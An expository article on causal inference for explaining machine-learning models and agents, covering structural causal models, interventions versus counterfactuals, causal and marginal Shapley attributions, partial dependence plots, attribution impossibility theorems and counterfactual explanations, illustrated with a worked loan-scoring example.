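# Causal inference for explaining machine-learning models and agents that act over time

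## Causal models and the questions they answer

Causal inference is the branch of statistics and computer science that studies interventions, meaning what happens to one quantity when somebody changes another. Most data analysis studies associations, meaning which quantities tend to rise and fall together. An association between two quantities often differs from the effect of changing one of them. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of visits to the doctor, which go together with illness, even though staying away does not make anyone healthier.

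Researchers apply causal inference to machine learning because people who ask for an explanation of a model usually want to know about causes. In *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, Moraffah, Karami and colleagues (2020) list typical questions, such as whether a particular feature caused a decision, or whether a credit system would have made the same decision about an applicant of another race or gender. Wang, Richardson and Robins point out in *Causal Inference* (2025) that conclusions about interventions require assumptions that the study of associations does not. Much of the work of answering causal questions is finding out which assumptions a given answer depends on.

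### Equations, arrows and noise

In the simplest case the thing to explain is a predictive model: a function, fitted to past examples, that takes a list of inputs and returns one output. Say a lender's model takes an applicant's income X1 and savings X2, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and returns

score = X1 + 2·X2.

A working model would have many more inputs and perhaps millions of fitted parameters, but two inputs are enough to show where the difficulties are.

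Outside the model, income and savings have a relation of their own, because people who earn more can put more aside. Let that relation be

X1 = U1
X2 = 0.5·X1 + U2.

U1 stands for everything that makes incomes differ. U2 stands for everything besides income that affects savings, such as thrift, an inheritance or a hospital bill; it averages zero and is independent of U1. The equations for income, savings and score form a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. The score's noise term is zero.

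Each equation is an assignment, so it describes causation in only one direction. The savings equation can be rearranged algebraically as X1 = 2·(X2 − U2), but the result is false as a causal claim, because a windfall in somebody's bank account does not raise her salary. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, remarks in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019) that a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

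Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give a general definition of a structural causal model with four parts: a set U of background variables, whose values are set outside the model; a set V of variables inside it; a function for each variable in V, which takes that variable's direct causes and its share of the background variables as inputs; and a probability distribution over U. Drawing values for U and running the functions in causal order gives every variable in V a value, so all the randomness comes from U. The definition also allows the background inputs to different functions to depend on one another, which is a way to represent an unmeasured common cause.

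A causal graph shows the dependencies in a causal model without the numbers. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. The loan example has the arrows X1 → X2, X1 → score and X2 → score. Savings (X2) are therefore a mediator, a variable through which income (X1) affects the score. One extra unit of income adds 1 point to the score directly and another point by increasing savings by half a unit. The loan example does not yet have a confounder, which is a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together without either causing the other.

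### Three levels of question

An applicant with income 2 and savings 4 has a score of 2 + 2·4 = 10. Asking for the score "if income is 4" is ambiguous. Pearl's ladder of causation, which sorts questions into three levels, resolves most of the ambiguity.

The bottom level is association, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where X happened to be x. In Pearl's example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well. At this level, the lender looks at all applicants whose income is 4. Their savings average 0.5·4 = 2, so their scores average 4 + 2·2 = 8. That is lower than the applicant's present score, even though their income is twice hers, because the average doesn't account for her having saved far more than people on her income usually do.

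Intervention, the middle level, concerns actions and is written P(y | do(x)). The operation do(X1 = 4) replaces the equation for X1 with X1 = 4 and leaves the other equations unchanged. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with an espresso machine. The barometer reading is good evidence of the boiler pressure, but breaking the barometer and forcing it to zero doesn't change the pressure. For the lender, do(X1 = 4) means giving every applicant an income of 4 and letting savings adjust. Savings then average 2 and scores average 8.

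Counterfactuals, at the top level, describe what would have happened in one observed case had something been different, with the noise of that case held fixed. An example is the question "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" Pearl writes P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was x′ and Y was y′. The calculation has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction.

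1. Infer the noise. The applicant has savings of 4, of which income accounts for 0.5·2 = 1, so her U2 is 3.
2. Change the equation. X1 = 4 replaces X1 = U1.
3. Recompute. Savings become 0.5·4 + 3 = 5, and the score becomes 4 + 2·5 = 14.

A counterfactual calculation first updates the noise distribution using what happened in the case at hand, whereas the calculation for an intervention on a population uses the original distribution. Kaddour and colleagues state this difference formally. Here the update leaves a single value, because one can solve the savings equation for U2. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write the whole counterfactual calculation as F_A(F⁻¹(x)), where F⁻¹ recovers the noise from the observed case x and F_A applies the changed equations to that noise. This requires invertible equations and no hidden confounders. If several noise values fit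 the same observation, the calculation gives a distribution of answers instead of a single one.

Schulte and Poupart split the top level into what-if questions and hindsight questions. In their example, a footballer who asks "What if I had taken a shot instead of passing?" is asking a what-if question. "I failed to score; what if I had taken a shot?" is a hindsight question because it also uses the outcome. The applicant's 14 is a hindsight answer in this sense, since it depends on the savings she actually had.

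### Changing the input and changing the world

A cruder way to find the score at income 4 is to type 4 into the income field, leave the savings field at 4, and run the model, which gives 4 + 2·4 = 12. This is an input intervention, which changes one of the model's inputs and keeps the others fixed. The figure of 14 came from a world intervention, which changes a quantity in the world, so that whatever it causes also changes before the model receives its inputs.

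Input interventions and world interventions replace different equations. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this precise by separating the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the algorithm. Normally each input is a copy of the corresponding feature. An input intervention on income cuts the link between the true income and the income input but leaves the link for savings intact, while a world intervention changes the income itself. With this separation, one can work out the effect of an input intervention knowing only that the inputs cause the output, without knowing whether income causes savings.

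| Reading of "income is 4" | Savings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average over people whose income is 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Average if everybody's income were set to 4 | 2 | 8 |
| This applicant, income field changed, savings field fixed | 4 | 12 |
| This applicant, had her income been 4 in the world | 5 | 14 |

The difference between 12 and 14 is the part of income's effect that passes through the mediator. Both numbers are correct. An engineer checking how strongly the model reacts to the income field needs 12, but that figure would mislead an applicant wondering about a better-paid job, who needs 14.

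In an example from Karimi and colleagues, a bank approves a loan when salary plus five times the account balance reaches $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. If only the salary input changes, she needs a salary of $100,000 to qualify. But if people looking for a home save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to her balance, so she qualifies at a salary $15,000 lower than the first calculation gives.

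Statisticians and researchers in explainable AI use the word "counterfactual" differently, which adds to the confusion. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025) compare the two uses in *From What Ifs to Insights*. Statisticians choose a change and look for its outcome, while researchers in explainable AI choose an outcome and look for a change to the inputs that would produce it. Such a change is usually called a counterfactual explanation. Raising the applicant's score from 10 to 12 would have required an income of 4 if only the input field were edited, but 3 if the income had changed in the world, where each extra unit adds two points.

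### When seeing and doing disagree

The first two rows of the table agree because, in this model, income has no cause except its own noise U1, which is independent of U2. Learning that someone earns 4 therefore gives no information about her U2, and setting her income to 4 does not change it. Schulte and Poupart state the general condition as a lemma: among cases that share the same values for all the direct causes of a variable, conditional and interventional probabilities are equal. Income has no direct causes in the model, so nothing needs to be held constant.

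A confounder breaks the agreement. Let family wealth W raise people's incomes and also, through gifts, their savings:

X1 = 2 + W + U1
X2 = 0.5·X1 + W + U2.

W, U1 and U2 are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and W and U1 each have variance 1. Average income is 2. Among people observed to have an income of 4, W and U1 each account for half of the excess of 2 on average, so W averages 1. Their savings average 2 + 1 = 3 and their scores average 10. If an intervention instead sets everyone's income to 4, W still averages zero, savings average 2, and scores average 8. The two-point difference in scores comes from the families' higher W, so a pay rise would not produce it.

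Confounding can even make the worse of two treatments look better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for patients whose rescaled ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients aged 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, while those on treatment 1 recover if it is below a lower cutoff, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, because all of them are old, while 37.5 per cent of those on treatment 1 do. But if everyone received treatment 0, 40 per cent would recover, compared with 30 per cent if everyone received treatment 1.

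### What the data can settle

A causal quantity is identifiable if the available data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Suppose the lender has recorded family wealth. It can then compare people with the same W and average the results over the whole population, using the formula

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w) · P(w),

where an integral replaces the sum for a continuous quantity such as wealth. This is backdoor adjustment, and for do(X1 = 4) it returns the correct average score of 8.

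Without a record of W, the question can't be answered from the data, because a world in which family wealth plays no part could produce the same data. In that world, incomes are just as spread out as before, and savings follow X2 = X1 − 1 plus a somewhat larger independent noise. With the right amount of noise, income and savings have the same joint normal distribution in both worlds, with the same averages, spreads and correlation, so no number of loan files could tell the two apart. Yet setting income to 4 in the world without W gives average savings of 3 and an average score of 10, while the average score in the world with W is 8. Pearl describes an inference procedure that takes assumptions, a question and data, and either produces a formula for the answer or stops and declares the question non-identifiable, as it would have to here.

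In a 2021 chapter, Bareinboim and colleagues prove the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data at one level do not determine the answers to questions at higher levels. More data at the same level or more computing time does not help. Partial knowledge of the mechanisms can help, and it is most often expressed as arrows missing from a causal graph.

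Some of that knowledge can be tested, since a missing arrow can imply that two variables are independent once a third is held constant, and the data may contradict this. But if every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, as in the graph of W, income and savings, the graph implies nothing testable, and Pearl concedes that the estimate then rests entirely on its assumptions. Experiments reduce this reliance on assumptions by answering questions about interventions directly. They still leave some counterfactuals unanswered, because nobody can observe what would have happened to a treated patient without the treatment.

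### What is easy and what is hard about a trained network

Those problems arise when someone studies a clinic or an economy from outside, but a trained network is much easier to study. Bareinboim and colleagues note in the same chapter that scientists who know the mechanisms themselves, as in Newtonian physics, can compute or simulate any causal fact they like. Whoever holds a network's files is in that position, because the network's functions are in the stored weights. If the network uses random numbers, one can save and reuse them. One can also set any input, or any number inside the network, run the rest of the computation, and repeat this on the same case any number of times. The 12 in the table is therefore exact and needs no statistical estimate.

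Many explanation methods already exploit this, whether or not they are called causal. LIME, a widely used explanation tool, runs the model on many altered copies of an input, and each run is an input intervention. In their survey, Moraffah and colleagues nevertheless place LIME among traditional methods, which they contrast with causal ones as considering only correlations. That contrast is less sharp than they suggest.

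Exact answers about the network apply only to the network. The lender's model may have learnt only associations, and according to Pearl the same is true of any system that only optimises some property of observed data, however sophisticated the objective. The weight of 2 on savings establishes that the savings field changes the score, but not that saving money makes people repay their loans. Shmueli and colleagues warn that explanations based on a model's correlations can lead to recommendations that have no effect in reality.

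It is also hard to choose a meaningful intervention. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) considers two inputs that are always equal, the output of a weather forecasting model (W1) and the forecast that a television presenter reads out (W2). Three predictors that return W1, W2 and 3·W1 − 2·W2 respectively give identical results on every real day. If we change only W2, their results differ, but this situation never occurs. The paper recommends considering why the inputs are equal, which here is that the weather model produces the forecast and the presenter repeats it. We can't learn this by running computations on the predictor.

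The network's files also lack information about how the world responds to a change. If one extra unit of income produces b extra units of savings, the applicant's counterfactual score at income 4 is 12 + 4·b. With the same network, that score is 14 when b is 0.5, 13.2 when b is 0.3, and 12 when income has no effect on savings. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) treats the predictor as one equation in a larger causal model and assumes that the input features do not cause one another, which here means setting b to zero. The paper acknowledges that this loses some generality. For a lender's customers, it would leave out the effect of income on savings, which they need in order to know how a change in income would affect their score.

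### Agents

An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, usually to collect as much numerical reward as it can, whereas a predictive model returns an output and stops. An agent's policy is the rule, often a neural network, it uses to choose actions based on what it observes and remembers. The standard model of the surroundings is a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. An episode is one run of an agent from start to end, and a trajectory is the record of its states, observations and actions.

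All of this fits into a structural causal model that repeats the same few equations at every time step. Bareinboim and colleagues, in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, model a shop's stockroom this way. The state is whether the stockroom is full, the action is whether to reorder, and the reward is the day's profit. Yesterday's action appears in the equation for today's state, so what an agent does affects what it observes later. The policy is the equation for the action, so replacing one policy with another is an intervention, and so is forcing a single action on a single day.

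The stockroom example also has a confounder, because unrecorded operating errors affect both the manager's orders and the profit. On days when the stockroom is empty and the manager happens not to reorder, profit averages 0.1. If the shop forbids reordering whenever the stockroom is empty, profit on those days averages 0.82. The usual description of a Markov decision process, a table of transition probabilities and average rewards, gives only one of these averages, and readers can't tell which without knowing how the data were collected.

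## Attributing a prediction to its input features

An attribution method divides one prediction among the inputs that produced it. For the lender's model, an attribution would show how many points of an applicant's score come from her income and how many come from her savings. One popular family of methods uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

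### The Shapley value

The calculation starts from the average prediction over the whole population and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. Each feature gets credit for the amount by which its arrival moves the expected prediction. That amount can depend on which features came earlier, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order. Let v(S) be the expected prediction for someone who knows only the features in the set S. Feature i then receives

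φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two features there are two orders, each with weight ½, so

φ_1 = ½·[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½·[v({1, 2}) − v({2})].

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four properties and states that only this formula has all of them. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. A feature that never changes v gets no credit, and two features that always change v by the same amount get equal credit. If v is a weighted sum of two other value functions, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs.

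All four properties concern how to share v, but they don't determine v itself. A trained model needs a number in every field, so it can't score an applicant whose savings are blank. Somebody has to decide how to fill in the blank, and much of the disagreement about Shapley values is about that decision.

### Filling in the missing features

Researchers mainly use three rules, where f is the model and x_S stands for the known values:

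- Conditioning draws the missing features from cases that share the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].
- Independent filling draws them from the whole population, whatever the known values are: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- A world intervention sets the known features and lets the structural causal model generate the others: v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The literature calls the results conditional, marginal and causal Shapley values. An example, the first half of which comes from Janzing and colleagues, shows how much they can differ. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns X1 and ignores X2, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values of X1 and X2 must sum to 0.5.

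With nothing known, v(∅) = 0.5 under every rule. Once X1 is 1 the model returns 1, so v({1}) and v({1, 2}) both equal 1. Only v({2}) is still open, and the formula becomes

φ_1 = ½·(1 − 0.5) + ½·(1 − v({2}))
φ_2 = ½·(v({2}) − 0.5) + ½·(1 − 1).

Under conditioning, X1 is 1 in every case where X2 is 1, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.25. Independent filling draws X1 from the whole population, where it averages 0.5, so v({2}) = 0.5. X1 then gets 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and X2 gets 0.

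The third rule requires knowing why the features are equal. If X1 causes X2, setting X2 to 1 has no effect on X1, which still averages 0.5, so the credits are again 0.5 and 0. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 to 1 makes X1 equal 1 as well, so v({2}) = 1 and each feature gets 0.25.

| Rule for the missing feature | v({2}) | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
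| Independent filling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| World intervention, X1 causes X2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| World intervention, X2 causes X1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a hidden common cause drives both features, the credits are 0.5 and 0, because setting X2 would again leave X1 alone.

### The dispute over which rule is right

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent filling. The model in the example ignores X2, so a method that gives X2 half the credit misdescribes the model. They argue that the right operation is an input intervention, which leaves the other inputs with their usual distribution. The second Shapley property, that a feature with no influence gets no credit, does not prevent the error because it applies to v, and under conditioning v depends on X2 even though f does not.

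Their paper was partly a response to SHAP, the software package that made Shapley values popular in machine learning. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its values by conditioning but used independent filling to approximate them. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the values should be defined by independent filling instead, and they warned other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

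Frye and colleagues object that independent filling runs the model on people who cannot exist, such as a husband in census data who has never married. They therefore condition on the revealed features, and they also drop the requirement of equal treatment. Their asymmetric Shapley values average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects, so the user needs to know only part of the causal order. In the example with X2 as the cause, the only permitted order reveals X2 first, so X2 gets the full 0.5 and X1 gets 0, even though X1 is the only input the model reads.

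One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts from census records whether somebody earns more than $50,000. Age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, in the order in which features were added. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to about 3 percentage points of the model's 85 per cent accuracy. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, and the asymmetric method credits it for what those features contribute.

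Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree that an explanation should include causal relations between features, but they use world interventions and keep all the orders. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared two days with temperatures of about 13 degrees, one in October and one in December. The model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Independent filling attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 degrees is cold for early October and warm for December. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, so the explanations for the two days differed.

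They also found a weakness in asymmetric values. Suppose a network returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs, X1 and X2, is 1. When it returns 1, each input gets a credit of ¼. Adding a zero-strength arrow from X1 to X2 doesn't change the data, but it changes the asymmetric credits to 0 for X1 and ½ for X2. A separate problem is that conditioning gives X1 credit for its correlation with X2 even when a hidden common cause produces that correlation.

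In the loan model, suppose an applicant has income 4 and savings 5, for a score of 14, and that incomes average 2. Savings then average 1 and scores average 4, so there are 10 points to divide between the two features. Independent filling gives 2 to income and 8 to savings, causal Shapley values give 3 and 7, and asymmetric values with income first give 4 and 6. The applicant's higher income adds 2 points by raising savings, and the three methods credit income with none, half and all of those points, respectively. The causal Shapley value of income isn't its total effect, because in half of the orders savings are fixed before income is set, so income can't change them.

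### Explaining the outcome instead of the model

A lender may care more about whether people repay than about their scores. *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2022) extends causal Shapley values to real-world outcomes like this. In its example, a video streaming company wants to know how much discounts, bugs and sales calls each contribute to keeping customers. The do-Shapley value uses v(S) = E[Y | do(x_S)], where Y is the real outcome. The model behind a causal Shapley value can be run on any input, but the company can't observe how the same customer would have acted under different conditions.

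The do-Shapley values therefore have to be identifiable from records. Jung and colleagues prove that they are if no variable is linked to a variable it directly affects by unmeasured common causes, either immediately or through a chain of other confounded variables. In simulations with three features and a known causal graph, they compared estimated importance rankings with the true one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Their most robust estimator scored 1.0, 0.8 and 0.93 on three types of graph, while conditional Shapley values scored −0.28, −0.74 and 0.52, so conditioning was a poor guide to causes even in these small linear systems. The simulations don't show how the estimator performs when the graph is wrong.

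An individual outcome also depends on luck, which a causal model represents as a noise term. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) adds the outcome's noise term as an extra player in the Shapley game. When the noise is simply added to the outcome, the noise term's credit is the difference between this person's noise and the average, and the other features' credit is unchanged. For a borrower who unexpectedly lost her job, the noise term would then receive a large attribution, and the effect of the job loss would not be attributed to her income and savings.

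Another variant measures how much each feature adds beyond what it inherits from its causes. *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Contributions via Structure Preserving Interventions* rewrites every variable in terms of the noise terms upstream of it and divides the credit among those noise terms. If X2 causes X1 in the example with duplicated features, X1 is a copy of X2 and adds nothing, so X2 gets all the credit.

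| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Conditional | How far does learning this value move one's estimate of the prediction? |
| Marginal (independent filling) | How does the program react to this input field? |
| Asymmetric | How much does a cause account for before its effects are known? |
| Causal | How does the prediction react when somebody sets this feature in the world? |
| do-Shapley | How does the real outcome react when somebody sets this feature in the world? |
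| Intrinsic | How much does this feature add to what it inherits? |

Most of the dispute disappears once the question is specified. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a forbidden field needs independent filling, because a conditional value would also attribute the prediction to fields that the model never reads. Someone worried that sex affects predictions through occupation would miss that effect by using independent filling. In both cases, the value is an average over feature orders, which is different from the effect of any single change.

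### Newer methods and their tests

With d features there are 2^d sets S, so computing Shapley values exactly takes exponential time unless v has extra structure to exploit, as *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes. Twenty features give about a million sets. Users also have to supply causal knowledge. The software package *shapr* (2025) computes asymmetric and causal values from a partial order, which the user specifies by sorting features into groups and putting the groups in causal order. For causal values, the user also states whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations within each group. For two duplicates in one group, answering yes gives credits of 0.5 and 0, while answering no gives 0.25 each.

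*Causal SHAP* (2025) learns the graph from data so that the user doesn't have to supply it. It uses the PC algorithm, which infers arrows from patterns of conditional independence, and then weights each feature's credit by the strength of its causal paths to the target. However, the data don't always determine the direction of an arrow. For example, if the only recorded variables are two features that duplicate each other, the data look the same whichever one is the cause.

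Two papers from 2026 change how credit is assigned. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* intervenes on arrows instead of variables and computes a feature's credit by summing over the arrows that leave it. Income in the loan example would collect credit for both its arrow to the score and its arrow to savings. *Causal Integrated Gradients* follows gradients, the slopes of the model's output, along causal paths instead of enumerating sets of features. Its synthetic benchmark has five runs for each number of features, with a random causal graph drawn in each run. The causal Shapley method used for comparison samples from the true structural causal model. Because the benchmark used coarser approximations of causal Shapley values as the number of features grew, the paper notes that the measured running times understate the gap in speed.

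*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. A predictor estimates M by averaging X and Y, which both equal 1 in this example, and 0.5 of credit is divided between them. The expected prediction is 0.889 when conditioning on Y = 1, because a high Y is evidence of a high X, but only 0.75 when setting Y to 1, because Y does not influence X. Setting Y instead of conditioning on it therefore lowers Y's credit from about 0.19 to 0.125. Y still receives some credit, even though it is an effect of M, because the predictor uses it as an input.

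The great advantage of worked cases and random graphs is that the right answer is known. The 2020 survey *Causality Learning* reported that almost no data with known answers existed for testing causal explanations. But a benchmark that gives the method the correct graph mainly tests the calculation. Heskes and colleagues left open whether causal values meet their users' needs, and said that user studies should test this.

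### When a partial dependence plot shows a causal effect

A partial dependence plot is a simpler tool built on independent filling. To draw one for income, an analyst sets everyone's income to the same value, leaves their other fields unchanged, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of incomes. The curve's height at income x is E[f(x, X_rest)], which is also v({1}) for a marginal Shapley value.

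Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this is the formula for backdoor adjustment, with the model's prediction in place of the average outcome E[Y | x, x_rest]. The plot can therefore be read as the causal effect of a feature on the real outcome if the model estimates that average well and the other inputs satisfy the backdoor criterion. The criterion requires that none of the other inputs be an effect of the feature, and that together they block every backdoor path, meaning any path between the feature and the outcome that begins with an arrow into the feature. Such paths usually come from common causes.

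Adding more inputs doesn't always help block back-door paths. If two variables both affect a third, holding the third constant makes the two dependent, which can open a closed path. Zhao and Hastie give a graph in which adjusting for one variable closes one back-door path but opens another, so the analyst has to include another variable.

The loan model fails the first part of the criterion for income because savings are an effect of income. The partial dependence plot for income rises by 1 point per unit, but the total effect is 2. The plot for savings has a slope of 2, which is correct because the only other input, income, is a cause of savings and blocks the back-door path. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which are the effects of changing one variable while every other variable keeps the value it would have had without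 the change. The paper also defines a total dependence plot, which uses a structural causal model to let the other variables respond. Its slope for income would be 2.

Zhao and Hastie applied their reading to a data set of 506 areas around Boston to study how much air pollution lowers house prices. They assumed that nitric oxide levels did not cause any of the other recorded features, such as crime or distance to the city centre, and that those features blocked all the back-door paths. They trained three kinds of model. The plots suggested that prices hardly react to pollution until it reaches about 0.67 on the data set's scale, and then drop. They did not claim that the drop was causal, since leftover confounding could also explain it.

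One model learnt that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A plot of the model's predictions could match the records perfectly and still be a dangerous basis for deciding whom to admit, because the lower risk depends on the policy of sending them to intensive care, which the decision would change.

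### How attributions go wrong

Independent filling and partial dependence both evaluate the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. In the duplicated example, they run it on (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model that returned 3·X1 − 2·X2 would agree with the original on every real input, yet its marginal credits would be 1.5 for X1 and −1 for X2 instead of 0.5 and 0. An analyst can detect this problem by checking whether the filled-in inputs resemble anything in the data. Conditioning avoids the problem and gives each input a credit of 0.25 for both models, but it no longer shows which input the model uses.

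Attributions can also change when a model is retrained. When two features are nearly duplicates, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first, and another run an equally accurate model that relies on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such collinearity no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, and verifies the proof with the proof-checking program Lean. A ranking that is right about each model changes from run to run, while one that always puts the first feature on top is wrong about the second model. This problem is also easy to detect by training the model several times and comparing the attributions.

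A wrong causal graph is harder to notice. Reversing the arrow between the duplicated features changes their credits from 0.5 and 0 to 0.25 each, but both sets add up to 0.5, as any Shapley attribution must. The sum therefore can't show which graph is right, and neither can the data when both graphs fit them equally well. An analyst can repeat the calculation with each plausible graph and report only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

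Hidden common causes can also distort an explanation that uses broad features. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* points out that causal methods usually assume no unmeasured confounding between the features and the prediction. This assumption is safe for pixels, which are everything an image classifier receives, but not for a feature such as an object's shape, because other properties of the image may vary with the shape and also affect the prediction.

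The most general objection is to what people infer from attributions, even when they are calculated correctly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its credits sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the credit it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline input and is often used to highlight the pixels behind an image classification.

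Completeness does not ensure that an attribution shows how changing a feature would change the prediction, even in a model with one feature. Suppose a score depends only on income, an applicant's score is 14 and the average is 4. Completeness requires the credit for income to be 10, the difference between the two scores, whether another unit of income would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged. A causal graph does not help here, because all the Shapley variants for explaining a model agree when there is only one feature.

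The theorem generalises this. Somebody wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near an input, such as "rising" and "falling", and sees only the attribution. Let sensitivity and specificity be the worst-case probabilities of deciding correctly when the second and the first hypothesis hold, respectively. For any decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

and a coin flip already achieves equality, with 0.5 for both. The proof constructs two models that behave as the two hypotheses require near the input, and adjusts them far away until their attributions match. This requires a class of models flexible enough to contain such pairs, which ordinary neural networks are. Linear models are not, and attributions work well for them.

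Attributions that fail in a theorem's worst case might still work on the models people actually train. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets, five tabular and three image. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. They then checked the predictions by varying the feature and running the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

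These results undermine a common use of attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured result. An attribution near zero doesn't support that conclusion, and a positive one doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output. An attribution correctly measures a feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, but few people want to know that share for its own sake.

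Their alternative is to test the model directly. Anyone who can run it can change the feature, look at the output and repeat. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90 per cent. They assume a known limit on how steeply the output can change, and count a feature as important if a 5 per cent change in its value moves the output by more than 1 per cent. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together.

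## Finding the change that would have altered a prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a model's inputs that would have altered its prediction, for example "if your income had been 6, the lender would have approved the loan". An attribution instead divides the prediction among the inputs. According to Shmueli and colleagues, the counterfactual method began in 2014 with a model that labelled websites as adult content. David Martens and Foster Provost explained each label by listing the words whose removal would have changed it.

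Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, extended the idea to tables of numbers. They wanted to help people understand an automated decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without learning how the model works. They define a counterfactual explanation as changing some variables while holding all the others constant, so it describes an input intervention.

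### Searching for the nearest input

Training a network keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input. For a model f, an input x and a wanted output y′, they look for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, they find the best x′ for one value of λ, increase λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. The search can get stuck at an input that is only better than its neighbours, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result.

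Suppose the lender approves scores of 14 or more. The applicant with income 2 and savings 4 scores 10, so she needs 4 more points. Any increases that satisfy

(change in income) + 2·(change in savings) = 4

would be enough, and the distance determines which of them the search returns. Minimising the sum of squared changes spreads the change over both features, giving an income of 2.8 and savings of 5.6. Minimising the sum of absolute changes puts all of it into savings, which rise to 6, because a unit of savings is worth twice as many points. If the search may change only income, it returns an income of 6.

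An answer that changes few features is called sparse, and it is easier to read and remember. To favor sparse answers, Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes to the features. They first divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, so a given change counts for less in a feature that varies a lot between people.

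They showed why this matters with a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search returned fractional and negative values for race, which the data coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Trying each permitted value and keeping the nearer answer fixed this, but two of the answers then contained earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, although the students' real averages were between 2.4 and 3.7. The search had treated large changes in grades as small because exam scores have a much wider range than grades.

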